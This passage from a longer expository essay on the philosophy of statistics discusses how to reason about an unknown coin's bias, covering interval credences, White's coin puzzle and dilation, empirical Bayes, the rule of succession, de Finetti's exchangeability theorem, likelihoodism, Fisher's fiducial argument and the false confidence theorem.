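Some philosophers and statisticians think it is a mistake to demand a single number. They represent your beliefs by a set of probability functions, which the encyclopedia compares to a committee whose members each have exact credences. For a fair coin, every member assigns heads a probability of 0.5. For a coin you know nothing about, the members' credences in heads cover every value from 0 to 1, and your credence is that whole interval.

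Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, explain the appeal of this with two coins. You know that one is fair. The other has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias. If your experience of ordinary coins affects your judgment, they suggest imagining a Martian who has never seen one. A standard Bayesian who follows the principle of indifference assigns a probability of one half to both heads and black, although only the probability for heads is based on evidence.

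Bayesians can reply that the difference shows up in other credences. After one head, a Bayesian with the uniform prior raises the probability of another to 2/3 for the biased coin but keeps it at 1/2 for the fair one. Brian Skyrms calls a credence's resistance to new evidence its *resiliency*. Resiliency answers the charge that exact credences can't represent how much evidence someone has. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer betting on the fair coin when there will be only one toss.

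A credence can be an interval instead of a single number. Someone whose credence in heads is exactly 0.5 will buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads for less than 50 cents and sell one for more. Someone whose credence is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 may buy only below 30 cents, sell only above 70 cents, and do neither in between. Declining both trades is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two tickets will choose one if a cent is added to it, but someone who can't compare them may still have no preference.

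The standard test is Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where most people prefer red to black but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Intervals fit both choices if people value a bet by the lowest credence in the set. Red has a credence of 1/3, while black could have any credence from 0 to 2/3. The results for a $100 prize are these:

| Winning colours | Credence | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
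| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) proposed a simple decision rule that describes such choices. Savage broke his own axioms when Ellsberg tried the problems on him.

These choices may not be reasonable. Another of Ellsberg's problems, which is similar to our pair of coins, involves two urns. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that they could toss a fair coin to choose the colour. As with the covered coin, this gives them a probability of one half of winning from the unknown urn, so they have no reason to pay extra to bet on the other. His reply works only if people can choose their own colour.

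According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, people make Ellsberg's choices because they apply rules of thumb suited to situations where somebody can rig the odds. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't. Exact credences can represent this suspicion, so the choices don't prove that anyone has interval credences. Some experiments have also found these choices to be less common than people usually assume.

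Representing credence by an interval can prevent learning from evidence. Suppose a coin's bias is either 0.3 or 0.7. Seven heads in ten tosses are about 30 times as probable under 0.7. If your credence in 0.7 ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 before the tosses, it ranges from 0.77 to 0.996 afterward. But if it ranged all the way from 0 to 1, it still does, and would even after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, because any credence strictly between 0 and 1 after the tosses can be reached from some starting credence in that range. Peter Walley, a leading theorist of imprecise probability, accepts this as a consequence of modelling complete ignorance and recommends slightly narrower intervals for practical work. That is sensible, but someone has to decide how much narrower, which brings back the problem of choosing a prior.

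Elga found that using intervals of probabilities creates a problem for decisions. Suppose bet A loses $10 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, and bet B does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if you are offered them one after the other and judge each by its worst case, you will turn down both. Defenders of intervals have proposed rules that forbid refusing both bets, though Bradley and Steele have argued that those rules lead to odd choices in other cases and that refusing both can be permissible.

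### White's coin puzzle

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle meant to show that interval credences are incoherent. You have no idea whether some statement q is true, such as "Charibert I of France reigned before Chilperic I", but White knows. He writes "q" on one side of a fair coin and "not q" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with "q" facing up.

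You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if q is true, so your credences in heads and in q must be equal. Before the toss, your credence in heads was one half. You don't seem to have learned anything from the toss about French kings or about whether the coin landed heads. If so, both credences are unchanged, and your credence in q must have been one half from the start. White concludes that you should have given q an exact credence of one half, in line with the principle of indifference.

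Defenders of intervals argue that the toss did tell you something about heads. Suppose a committee member's credence in q is x. The coin shows "q" if q is true and it lands heads (probability x/2), or if q is false and it lands tails (probability (1 − x)/2). These add up to 1/2, so after seeing "q" the member's credence in heads is (x/2)/(1/2), which is x. For a member who was nearly sure of q, seeing "q" is strong evidence of heads. It is irrelevant only for a member with x = 1/2. Since the committee's values of x cover the whole range from 0 to 1, its credences in heads spread from exactly 0.5 to that same range, an effect called *dilation*.

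The calculation is correct, but the result is peculiar. If the coin had shown "not q", the new credence in heads would be 1 − x, and the interval would again run from 0 to 1. So you know before the toss that you will have no definite credence in heads after it, whichever side you see. Under van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, you should already have the credence you expect to have later. But giving up your credence of one half now would mean ignoring that the coin is fair. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that anyone who keeps the orthodox interval theory must find a compelling reason to reject Reflection.

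The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one reply, that the interval leaves out part of what you believe. A committee member who was sure of q becomes sure of heads on seeing "q" and sure of tails on seeing "not q". Each member's present credence is the average of the credences that member expects to have later, so every member obeys Reflection. The two later states look the same only because their intervals have the same endpoints. This reply removes the strict contradiction, but it is still odd that evidence can be certain to leave someone less opinionated.

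If this loss of opinion is a defect, dropping numerical credences doesn't fix it. Eva and Stern show that a similar loss can follow from some very weak rules for judgments such as "I am at least as confident of this as of that." Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two possible repairs: changing the updating rule or ruling out the sets of credences that dilate.

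A frequentist may find dilation less strange. Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle*, imagines many rounds of the game, each with a new statement. Before a toss, the only reference class is all the tosses, half of which land heads. After "q" appears, the toss also belongs to the class of tosses that landed with "q" up. In that class, heads comes up as often as the statements are true, which could be always, never or anything in between. On this account, you know the relevant frequency before the toss, but afterward you also have a narrower class whose frequency you don't know.

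White objected that people who suspend judgment after seeing "q" would refuse to pay 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, although buying one in every round would make money. Lingamneni answers that trading at 50 cents after every toss is risky too. An opponent who gets 70% of questions about French history right could buy tickets on heads only when "q" is showing and he thinks it is true. He would win 70% of the time and gain an average of 20 cents a ticket.

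Lingamneni's frequentist therefore asks how the offers are selected. If the seller offers 33-cent tickets after every toss, half of them will win, so they are worth buying. If the seller withholds one offer in a hundred, the share of winners can hardly change, so they are still worth buying. But if the seller decides each time after seeing the coin, he may be offering tickets only when he expects them to lose.

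This is good advice and relies only on frequencies, but Bayesians can follow it too. If they know that the opponent is right 70% of the time, his wish to buy a ticket on heads is evidence that raises their credence in heads to 0.7, so they won't sell for 50 cents. The example is a reason not to offer everyone the same price, but it doesn't count against a credence of one half when nobody is offering a bet. Yudkowsky's question was about one covered coin with no series of bets, and Lingamneni's frequentist considers the search for the right credence in such cases a pseudoproblem.

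## Where a prior for a coin's bias can come from

Restricting "probability" to repeatable processes allows a prior for a coin's bias, θ, when the coin is drawn from a bag of known contents. Frequentists can also accept priors from less convenient sources, as long as θ varies in a process that somebody could repeat.

### Priors that are frequencies

The urns that von Mises used to interpret confidence intervals can also supply a prior. If someone repeatedly picks an urn at random and draws from it, the different values of θ come up with stable frequencies over many rounds, and these frequencies are the prior. To get the posterior, von Mises kept only the rounds whose result matched the observed one, which for the coin is seven heads in ten, and took the frequencies of θ among them. Every number in Bayes's theorem is then a frequency. Von Mises thought that the theorem completely settles what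 we can say about θ when we know the prior, and he called some statisticians' hostility to it "completely unfounded".

His practical reservation was that in most applications people know "nothing or almost nothing" about the prior, so the theorem gives no answer. Confidence intervals, which he considered compatible with the theorem, still work then. After he gave his lecture, Abraham Wald told him that, as Neyman had suggested, their coverage holds even if nobody picks the urns at random.

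Johnson (2020), a present-day frequentist, takes a similar line in *Decision Making in Drug Development via Inference on Power*, accepting a probability distribution for θ only if some real mechanism lets us sample values of θ. Johnson also objects to treating θ as drawn from the prior and then, once the data are in, from the posterior, since it can have been drawn only once. Von Mises's procedure avoids this problem because its posterior describes the values of θ in some of the original rounds rather than another draw, but the objection is stronger when nobody drew the coin from anything.

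### Learning the prior from many coins

A frequentist who doesn't know the prior in advance can estimate it from data. Suppose a factory has made 10,000 coins, some with θ = 0.3 and the rest with θ = 0.7, in unknown proportions. We toss every coin ten times, and 30.8% of the 100,000 tosses land heads. If a share p of the coins has θ = 0.7, the expected share of heads is 0.3 + 0.4p, so we estimate that p is about 2%. That estimate can serve as the prior probability that a coin picked at random from the factory has θ = 0.7.

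About 53 of the 200 coins with θ = 0.7 will land heads seven times, and so will about 88 of the other 9,800. Only 38% of the coins with seven heads therefore favour heads, even though any one of them, looked at alone, seems to, because seven heads is about 30 times as probable if θ is 0.7 as if it is 0.3.

This method is called *empirical Bayes*. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024), a tutorial that stresses the method's frequentist interpretation, illustrates it with a 1951 example by the statistician Herbert Robbins, who also estimated an unknown proportion p from a whole batch of problems. The tutorial warns that ignoring the rest of the batch can give much worse results. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) adds that if the prior matches how the parameters actually arise, the posterior is a frequentist quantity and needs no Bayesian interpretation.

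The parameters don't have to be random. *A nonparametric regression alternative to empirical Bayes approaches to simultaneous estimation* (2022) describes empirical Bayes as *pretending* that they are. Robbins and Charles Stein studied cases with three or more unknown quantities, each measured with normally distributed error. Willard James and Stein found an estimator that pulls all the measurements toward zero. Whatever the true values are, its total squared error is smaller on average than that of estimating each quantity by its own measurement. A frequentist can accept this guarantee without believing that the values came from a prior.

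In the coin-flipping experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, the share of heads ranged from 48.0% for a Canadian quarter, flipped only 100 times, to 52.8% for an Indian two-rupee coin, flipped 1,046 times. Most of that variation was luck. Their statistical model put the standard deviation of θ between kinds of coin at only 0.0018. With a prior centred on 0.5 and that standard deviation, the estimate for the two-rupee coin drops from 52.8% to 50.04%. Under the same prior, if another ordinary coin lands heads in seven of ten flips, the probability that it favours heads rises only from 0.5 to about 0.506.

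This prior suits the found coin only if that coin resembles the ones in the experiment. A visibly bent coin doesn't, and nobody has tossed thousands of coins bent in the same way. Even a prior made entirely of frequencies requires someone to judge which population the coin belongs to, which is the reference class problem again.

Norm Matloff calls himself a frequentist for anything that affects the public, but he accepts priors based on data. In an exchange on the social network X, he wrote that "Empirical Bayes is fine", and that an analysis becomes frequentist if earlier data really do justify its prior (Matloff, 2025, *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*). He objects to priors that express a feeling, because researchers can't check a feeling against data as they can an assumption. He is happy for people to use such priors for private decisions,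 such as investing in shares, but not in medical research.

Frank Harrell, who had moved from frequentist to Bayesian methods, replied that frequentists overrate how well they can check their assumptions. He said it takes a surprisingly large sample to know that a variable is approximately normal. The coin's model has a similar weakness, since ten tosses can hardly reveal whether each toss influences the next. Harrell is right about small samples, but more tosses can at least test a model of the tosses, while they can't test a prior on a single coin's θ.

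Some Bayesians dislike empirical Bayes too. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) reports a remark by the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley that the only thing worse than a frequentist is an empirical Bayesian. The paper itself criticizes empirical Bayesians for having the formal apparatus of Bayes without its discipline. One concern is that the simplest versions estimate the prior from the data and then treat the estimate as exact. This does little harm with 10,000 coins, but with five, the estimated share p could be badly wrong, and the posterior would not reflect that uncertainty.

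### One coin with no population

For a single coin with no relevant population, a Bayesian has to get the prior from somewhere else. Lynn's *Bayes' Ball Statistics* describes how Bayes imagined throwing a ball onto a table so that it was equally likely to stop anywhere along the width, then throwing more balls the same way and noting on which side of the first they landed. Let θ be the first ball's distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the table's width, and count each later ball as heads if it stops to the left of the first. Then θ has a uniform prior, and each later ball has probability θ of being heads.

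After seven heads and three tails, Bayes's theorem multiplies this flat prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the area under it is 1:

p(θ | 7 heads in 10) = 1,320 θ^7 (1 − θ)^3

This curve belongs to the *beta* family. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and mean a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b, so the posterior is Beta(8, 4). Its mean is 2/3, and its peak is at 0.7.

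Counting also gives the probability that θ is above 0.5. Of the eleven balls thrown, seven lie to the left of the first, so the first is the eighth from the left. It lies in the right half of the table exactly when at most seven balls are in the left half. Of the 2,048 equally probable ways for the eleven balls to fall into the two halves, 1,816 meet this condition, which gives a probability of 0.887.

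A frequentist can accept the 0.887 for the table because anyone could throw the first ball again. But nobody threw a ball to set the found coin's θ. According to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), Bayes came to doubt that everyone would find his starting assumption reasonable.

Someone who thinks the coin looks normal might prefer a prior concentrated near 0.5, such as Beta(20, 20), which puts about 95% of its probability between 0.35 and 0.65. After the same ten tosses, it becomes Beta(27, 23). Bartoš and colleagues used a far narrower prior, Beta(5000, 5000), to represent their background knowledge that any tendency toward heads or tails would be tiny. All three priors start with a probability of 0.5 that the coin favours heads, but they give these results:

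| Prior | Mean of θ after 7 heads in 10 | Probability that θ > 0.5 after 7 in 10 | Mean of θ after 7,000 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.887 | 0.700 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.540 | 0.716 | 0.699 |
| Beta(5000, 5000) | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.600 |

Bayesians often say that enough data make the choice of prior unimportant, and von Mises gave a version of this result for any continuous prior. How many tosses are enough depends on the prior, as the last column shows. A Beta(5000, 5000) prior affects the mean as much as 10,000 extra tosses, half of them heads, so 10,000 real tosses with 70% heads move the mean only from 0.5 to 0.6. Long before then, a sensible person would have decided that the coin was not ordinary and that the prior was a mistake.

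Matloff argues that if the different priors in such a comparison give essentially the same result, we are back in the frequentist realm, and if they give different results, nobody can say which is correct. Agreement isn't as simple as he suggests, because a posterior that hardly depends on the prior is still a distribution for θ, which the restriction doesn't allow for the found coin. But disagreement is a real problem after only ten tosses. Another participant in the exchange replied that it is useful to see how far experts' answers differ. That is a good reason to publish several posteriors, but a reader still doesn't know whether to believe 0.887 or 0.716.

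### The rule of succession

The mean of the posterior is also the probability that the next toss will land heads. If we knew θ, that probability would be θ, and since we don't, we average θ over the posterior. With the uniform prior, r heads in m tosses give

P(next toss is heads) = (r + 1)/(m + 2)

This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. For seven heads in ten, it gives 8/12, a little less than the observed share of 0.7.

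Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. People have ridiculed him for this ever since, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what governs days and seasons. The rule was meant for someone who knows only the count of past successes, and anyone who has handled coins knows more than that. After a single head, the rule gives a probability of 2/3 for another, while a Beta(20, 20) prior gives a more believable 0.51.

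The rule also works poorly for outcomes that never vary. If all n tosses so far have been heads, it gives a probability of only 1/2 that the next n + 1 will all be heads. After 10,000 heads in a row, it still gives a 1/2 chance of at least one tail in the next 10,001 tosses, though most people would have concluded long before then that both sides of the coin were heads. The uniform prior can't lead to that conclusion because it gives zero probability to every exact value of θ, including 1.

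*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a remedy that Haldane, a British scientist, proposed in 1932. He gave the general law, in this case "every toss lands heads", its own prior probability and spread the rest uniformly over the possible biases. If the law starts with a probability of 1/2, ten heads in a row raise it to 11/12. The probability that the next eleven tosses are all heads is then 23/24, compared with 1/2 under Laplace's rule. This is much closer to common sense, but the improvement comes entirely from assuming more in the prior, and a starting probability of 1/2 is high for a coin found in the street.

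In 1799, the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived Laplace's formula from a different model. They considered drawing without replacement from an urn that holds a fixed number of balls, where every possible mixture of two colours is equally probable. After r white balls in m draws, the probability that the next ball is white is again (r + 1)/(m + 2), however many balls the urn held at the start. The unknown quantity in this model is the number of white balls, which someone could count, so the model needs no unknown chance. Zabell uses an idea of de Finetti's to explain why the two formulas agree.

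### Exchangeable tosses

De Finetti denied that a coin has an unknown probability of heads, so he couldn't interpret a prior for θ as beliefs about that probability. He started from a person's beliefs about the tosses. Those beliefs are *exchangeable* if changing the order of the results never changes their joint probability. The probability of a sequence of three tosses, for example, then depends only on how many heads it contains, so HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable.

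Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. With a uniform prior, each of those three sequences has a probability of 1/12, but the probability of heads rises from 1/2 at the start to 3/4 after two heads. Fortini and Petrone explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) that someone who treated the tosses as independent would learn nothing from them. For someone with the uniform prior, the tosses are dependent because each gives her information about the others, even though no toss physically affects the next.

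Fortini and Petrone use the example of drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn of unknown composition. Von Mises would ask how often urns like this one come up. Fortini and Petrone instead treat the composition as fixed but unknown, not as something that has been sampled. In their view, exchangeability describes how a person uses information, not how the draws are produced.

De Finetti's *representation theorem* connects such beliefs to priors. According to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025), he first proved it for two outcomes in 1929. Suppose a person's beliefs about an endless sequence of tosses are exchangeable. Then:

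- She gives probability 1 to the claim that the relative frequency of heads approaches some limit.
- Her beliefs about that limit form a single distribution μ (mu) over the range from 0 to 1, and for any number of tosses n,

P(k heads in n tosses) = C(n, k) ∫₀¹ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dμ(θ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tosses are heads, so C(10, 7) is 120. The formula averages the usual probability for a coin of known bias over μ. So she makes the same predictions as someone who believes the coin has an unknown bias θ and uses μ as the prior for it.

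To see why the theorem holds, suppose she has beliefs about a very large number of tosses, N. Given that K of them land heads, exchangeability makes every order of heads and tails equally probable. Her probabilities are then the same as for randomly drawing all the balls, one by one, from an urn with K balls marked "heads" and N − K marked "tails". Her beliefs are therefore a mixture of such urns, each weighted by her probability for that value of K. This much is exact for any finite N.

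The first ten tosses correspond to the first ten balls drawn. Each draw noticeably changes the mix of remaining balls in a small urn, but hardly changes it in a large one. If 70% of the balls are marked "heads", the probability of seven heads in ten draws is 0.372 with 20 balls, 0.281 with 100 and 0.268 with 1,000. For independent tosses with θ = 0.7, it is 0.267. As N grows without limit, draws from each urn become equivalent to tosses of a coin with θ = K/N, and her weights for the urns become the prior.

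This also explains the coincidence Zabell discusses. Laplace's coin and the Swiss mathematicians' urn both lead to exchangeable beliefs, and both make every possible number of heads (or white balls) equally probable. Together, these two properties determine the probability of every sequence of outcomes, so the predictions must agree.

### When the sequence is short

De Finetti's theorem can fail when a sequence can't be extended indefinitely while remaining exchangeable. If an urn holds one "heads" ball and one "tails" ball and we draw both without replacement, the results HT and TH each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no prior μ over the chance of heads θ can reproduce these probabilities. Two heads never occur, so the average of θ² over μ would have to be 0, which requires θ to be 0 with probability 1. Two tails never occur either, so the average of (1 − θ)² would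 also have to be 0, which requires θ to be 1 with probability 1.

The draws can't be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence, because the urn is empty after two. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that the theorem holds approximately when a sequence is part of a longer exchangeable one. If k tosses are the first k of n exchangeable tosses, some prior gives every event in those k tosses a probability within 4k/n of the right one. For ten tosses out of 10,000, the error is at most 0.004. For the urn with two balls, k and n are both 2, so the limit is 4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

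*Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) notes that practitioners use de Finetti's theorem as an approximation because every real experiment is finite. The approximation is very good for a coin that someone could toss thousands of times. A strict follower of de Finetti can also avoid the infinite sequence by replacing θ with the share of heads in, say, the next 10,000 tosses.

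### Does the theorem get rid of chance?

According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the theorem shows someone who recognises only degrees of belief why statisticians use parameters and why she should expect frequencies to settle down, without referring to any objective chance. Under mild conditions, her posterior also concentrates around the observed share of heads as she sees more tosses, which they regard as an answer to Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past.

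But the theorem concerns what she expects to happen. Someone with exchangeable beliefs is certain that the frequency of heads will approach a limit, yet she could be wrong. The frequency may keep drifting if the person tossing the coin gradually changes technique.

She can also miss obvious patterns. Suppose 1,000 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Under the uniform prior, she counts 500 heads and gives the next toss a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, just as she would if the heads and tails had come in an irregular order. She can't use the order because she assumes the tosses are exchangeable. Order can matter in real tosses too, as it did in the coin-flipping experiment.

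De Finetti's followers can respond by making a weaker judgement than full exchangeability. Fortini and Petrone discuss *partial exchangeability*, which can, for example, take account of how often heads follows heads and how often it follows tails. This would let an observer learn an alternating pattern. But she still has to decide which judgement suits the coin. A believer in objective chance can answer that full exchangeability suits independent tosses with a constant θ. De Finetti would have to appeal to the observer's other beliefs about coins and the people who toss them.

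*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) describes coherent exchangeable prediction as equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown law. Given this equivalence, de Finetti can treat the unknown law as a mathematical convenience, while someone who believes in objective chance can treat exchangeable beliefs as the right response to a real but unknown chance. Fortini and Petrone warn that the usual notation may misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists, but the theorem doesn't rule one out. In his 1974 preface, quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti called his view reductionist only "in a methodological sense" and compatible with any philosophical position. He was right in that limited sense, because the calculations don't require objective chance.

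The theorem leaves μ entirely to the believer, so it doesn't provide a prior that the restriction would allow. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(20, 20) both give exchangeable beliefs. So does complete certainty that θ is 0.5, under which the probability of heads stays at one half even after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. For the found coin, 0.887 and 0.716 are still the credences of two people who began with different opinions.

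## Likelihood and possibility: measuring support without probability

Two people can have credences of 0.887 and 0.716 that the coin favours heads and still agree about the likelihoods. For both of them, seven heads in ten tosses has a probability of 0.267 if θ is 0.7 and 0.117 if θ is 0.5. Some statisticians would use only these likelihoods. They hold that data can support one value of θ more than another, and that we can measure by how much, without giving any value a probability.

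### How likelihood got its name

As a student in 1912, Fisher proposed estimating a parameter as the value that makes the observed data most probable, which for the coin is 0.7. In 1917 the statistician Karl Pearson and several colleagues mistook this for an application of Bayes's theorem and substituted a prior they thought more suitable. *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* (Zabell, 1992) describes how much this annoyed Fisher. He complained that their method turned a sample correlation of 0.600 into 0.462, only 0.002 above the value they had assumed to be most probable before seeing the data.

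In 1921 Fisher replied by giving the quantity he was maximising its own name, "likelihood". Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?*, quotes his statement that "two radically distinct concepts have been confused under the name of 'probability'". Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, quotes a blunter sentence from the same paper: "We can know nothing of the probability of hypotheses or hypothetical quantities." For Fisher a probability was a share of a population, and a sample can't show how often different values of a parameter arise. He made an exception for a parameter drawn from a known population, like the coin from the bag. His position in 1921 was therefore very close to the restriction.

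A year later Fisher raised the problem already met with θ and θ², that an even spread of credence on one scale is uneven on another. As his second scale he used an angle φ (phi), defined by sin φ = 2θ − 1, which is 0° for a fair coin and 90° for one that always lands heads. After seven heads in ten tosses, the probability that the coin is biased towards heads is 0.887 with an even spread over θ and 0.898 with an even spread over φ. The likelihoods are the same on both scales, and the best-supported angle, 23.6°, corresponds to θ = 0.7.

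Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, suggested that eminent mathematicians had given probabilities to hypotheses for more than a century because they knew that conclusions from data are uncertain and had no other mathematics of uncertainty. He now called likelihood a second "numerical measure of rational belief", suited to reasoning from a sample to a population, whereas probability is suited to reasoning from a population to a sample. Fisher (1936), in *Uncertain Inference*, added that there was no assurance that even the two together could describe every kind of uncertainty worth discussing.

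This challenges the premises of the Bayesian arguments. Cox's theorem, for example, assumes that every statement has a degree of belief given by a single number. Likelihood gives a number to "θ is 0.5" and to "θ is 0.7" but none to "θ is 0.5 or 0.7", so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Ratios without sums

To compare two values of θ, we divide one likelihood by the other. Seven heads in ten tosses support θ = 0.7 over θ = 0.5 by a factor of 0.267/0.117, or 2.28. In his 1972 book *Likelihood*, the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards based statistical inference on such comparisons. He measured *support* by the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is 0.82 here. Support from independent experiments adds, so another ten tosses with seven heads would bring it to 1.65, which corresponds to a ratio of 5.2. In his later historical article, Edwards thought that a word suggesting support might have been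 better than "likelihood".

The American statistician Richard Royall defended a similar view in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). He distinguished three questions after an experiment: how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another, what to believe, and what to do. Likelihood ratios answer only the first. To illustrate the scale, Royall compared an urn of white balls with an urn that is half white. Drawing three white balls in a row, with replacement, gives a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in favour of the all-white urn, which he considered fairly strong evidence. Five in a row give a ratio of 32, which he considered strong. By that standard, a ratio of 2.28 is weak evidence.

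Likelihood ratios also come with a guarantee that a frequentist can accept. If θ is 0.5, the probability of getting data that favour some other chosen value by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. In ten tosses, for example, the data favour 0.7 over 0.5 by a factor of 8 or more only if there are nine or ten heads, which a fair coin produces only 1.1% of the time.

Adding likelihoods makes no sense, however, because each one comes from a different probability distribution. The 0.267 is a share of tosses with one coin, and the 0.117 is a share of tosses with another. Fisher compared the likelihood of "A or B" to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant. The likelihoods of θ = 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 add up to 1.19, which is too large for a probability, and including more values in between would make the total as large as we like.

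This leaves a serious gap, because most interesting hypotheses cover many values. "The coin favours heads" includes θ = 0.7, with a likelihood of 0.267, and θ = 0.99, with a likelihood of about 0.0001. One could compare the highest likelihood under each hypothesis, which gives a ratio of 2.28 in favour of "above 0.5" over "0.5 or below". One could instead average the likelihoods under each hypothesis, but this requires weights, which amount to a prior. The ratio is 7.8 with the uniform prior and 2.5 with Beta(20, 20). Royall accepted the limitation and applied his rule only to hypotheses under which the data have a definite probability.

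Another difficulty is that it is easy to invent a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly. Suppose the tosses came out HHTHHHTHTH. The hypothesis that fate had fixed exactly this sequence gives it a probability of 1, while a fair coin gives it 1/1,024, so the likelihood ratio in favour of fate is 1,024. Royall's answer to such examples was that the evidence does favour the odd hypothesis, but we still disbelieve it because it was so implausible beforehand. This answer is consistent, but it means that we can't decide what to believe from likelihood ratios alone. We also need to consider how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, which a Bayesian expresses with a prior.

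### The fiducial argument

In 1930 Fisher himself began to give parameters probabilities without a prior, using the fiducial argument that Neyman dismissed.

Suppose an instrument measures lengths with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 mm. Whatever the true length, 5% of readings exceed it by more than 1.645 mm. If the instrument reads 100 mm, Fisher would conclude that the true length has a 5% probability of being below 98.355 mm. Repeating this for every percentage gives a probability distribution for the length, centred on 100 mm.

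In his 1930 example, Fisher took a correlation of 0.99 calculated from four pairs of observations and inferred a probability of 1 in 20 that the population correlation is below 0.765. An application that Zabell traces to Fisher's colleague E. J. Maskell uses Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The cross-fertilised plants were on average 20.93 eighths of an inch taller, and the 95% limits for the true difference are 0.03 and 41.83.

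At first this was hardly a reversal of what Fisher had written in 1921, though it looks like one. Zabell points out that the original argument was almost the same as Neyman's later theory of confidence intervals. In 1930 Fisher tied the 1 in 20 to repeated sampling, and noted that the share could be different, say 1 in 10, among samples that all had a correlation of exactly 0.99. Read this way, the probability describes the procedure, which is consistent with reserving the word for repeatable sampling. The conflict arose as Fisher increasingly treated it as a probability about the single case at hand.

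If we know that the object in the example is at least 99 mm long, the fiducial distribution still gives a 16% probability that it is shorter. Fisher came to accept that the argument works only when there is no prior information of this kind. Different summaries of the same data could also give different distributions, so he required the summary to retain all the relevant information. Extending the argument to several parameters at once caused further conflicts.

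In 1956 Fisher argued that we can apply the long-run figure to one sample provided that the sample does not belong to a *recognisable subset*, a group that we can pick out from the data and in which the figure would be different. This sensible condition resembles the conditioning that frequentists use for the jelly bean counter. Fisher believed that his standard example, the mean of normally distributed measurements with an unknown spread, satisfied it, but in 1963 Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen proved that it does not for samples of two measurements. The true mean lies between the two measurements half the time. If we keep only the pairs whose sum is at most 1.5 times their difference, ignoring signs, it lies between them more than half the time, whatever the true mean and spread. The statistician Leonard Savage described fiducial inference as an attempt to make "the Bayesian omelet without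 breaking the Bayesian egg", and Zabell calls it Fisher's "one great failure".

The argument never gave an exact probability for a coin's bias because, as Fisher explained, it requires continuous measurements and yields only inequalities for counts. For seven heads in ten tosses, it puts the probability that the coin favours heads between 0.828 and 0.945, depending on whether the upper tail includes the observed seven heads. The uniform prior gives 0.887, exactly halfway between those bounds.

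### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, argue that the problem lies in using probability at all when there is no real prior information. If they are right, finding a better method than Fisher's for assigning probabilities would not solve it.

Their theorem covers any rule that turns data Z into a probability distribution Q for a parameter, as long as the distribution has a density, so that it gives no single value a positive probability. Bayesian posteriors from a smooth prior and fiducial distributions both qualify. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, a review of the research that followed, defines the *false confidence rate* of a hypothesis H as

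FCR(α, H) = sup P_θ{Q_Z(H) > 1 − α}, taken over all θ for which H is false

To find the false confidence rate of H, we look at every θ that makes H false, find the probability that the rule will still give H a probability above 1 − α, and take the largest of these figures (strictly, their least upper bound). The theorem states that for any α and τ (tau) between 0 and 1, some H has a false confidence rate greater than τ. This means that however high we set the threshold 1 − α, the rule will give some false hypothesis a probability above it as often as we like.

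The coin gives an easy example. Suppose it is exactly fair, and let H be the false claim that θ differs from 0.5 by more than 0.001. With a uniform prior, seven heads in ten tosses give H a probability of 99.7%. The lowest probability that any result of ten tosses can give H is 99.5%, which comes from five heads. A person who treats 99% as enough for confidence will therefore always be confident of this false claim. The general proof works in the same way. If an interval around the true value is small enough, the claim that θ lies outside it gets a probability close to 1.

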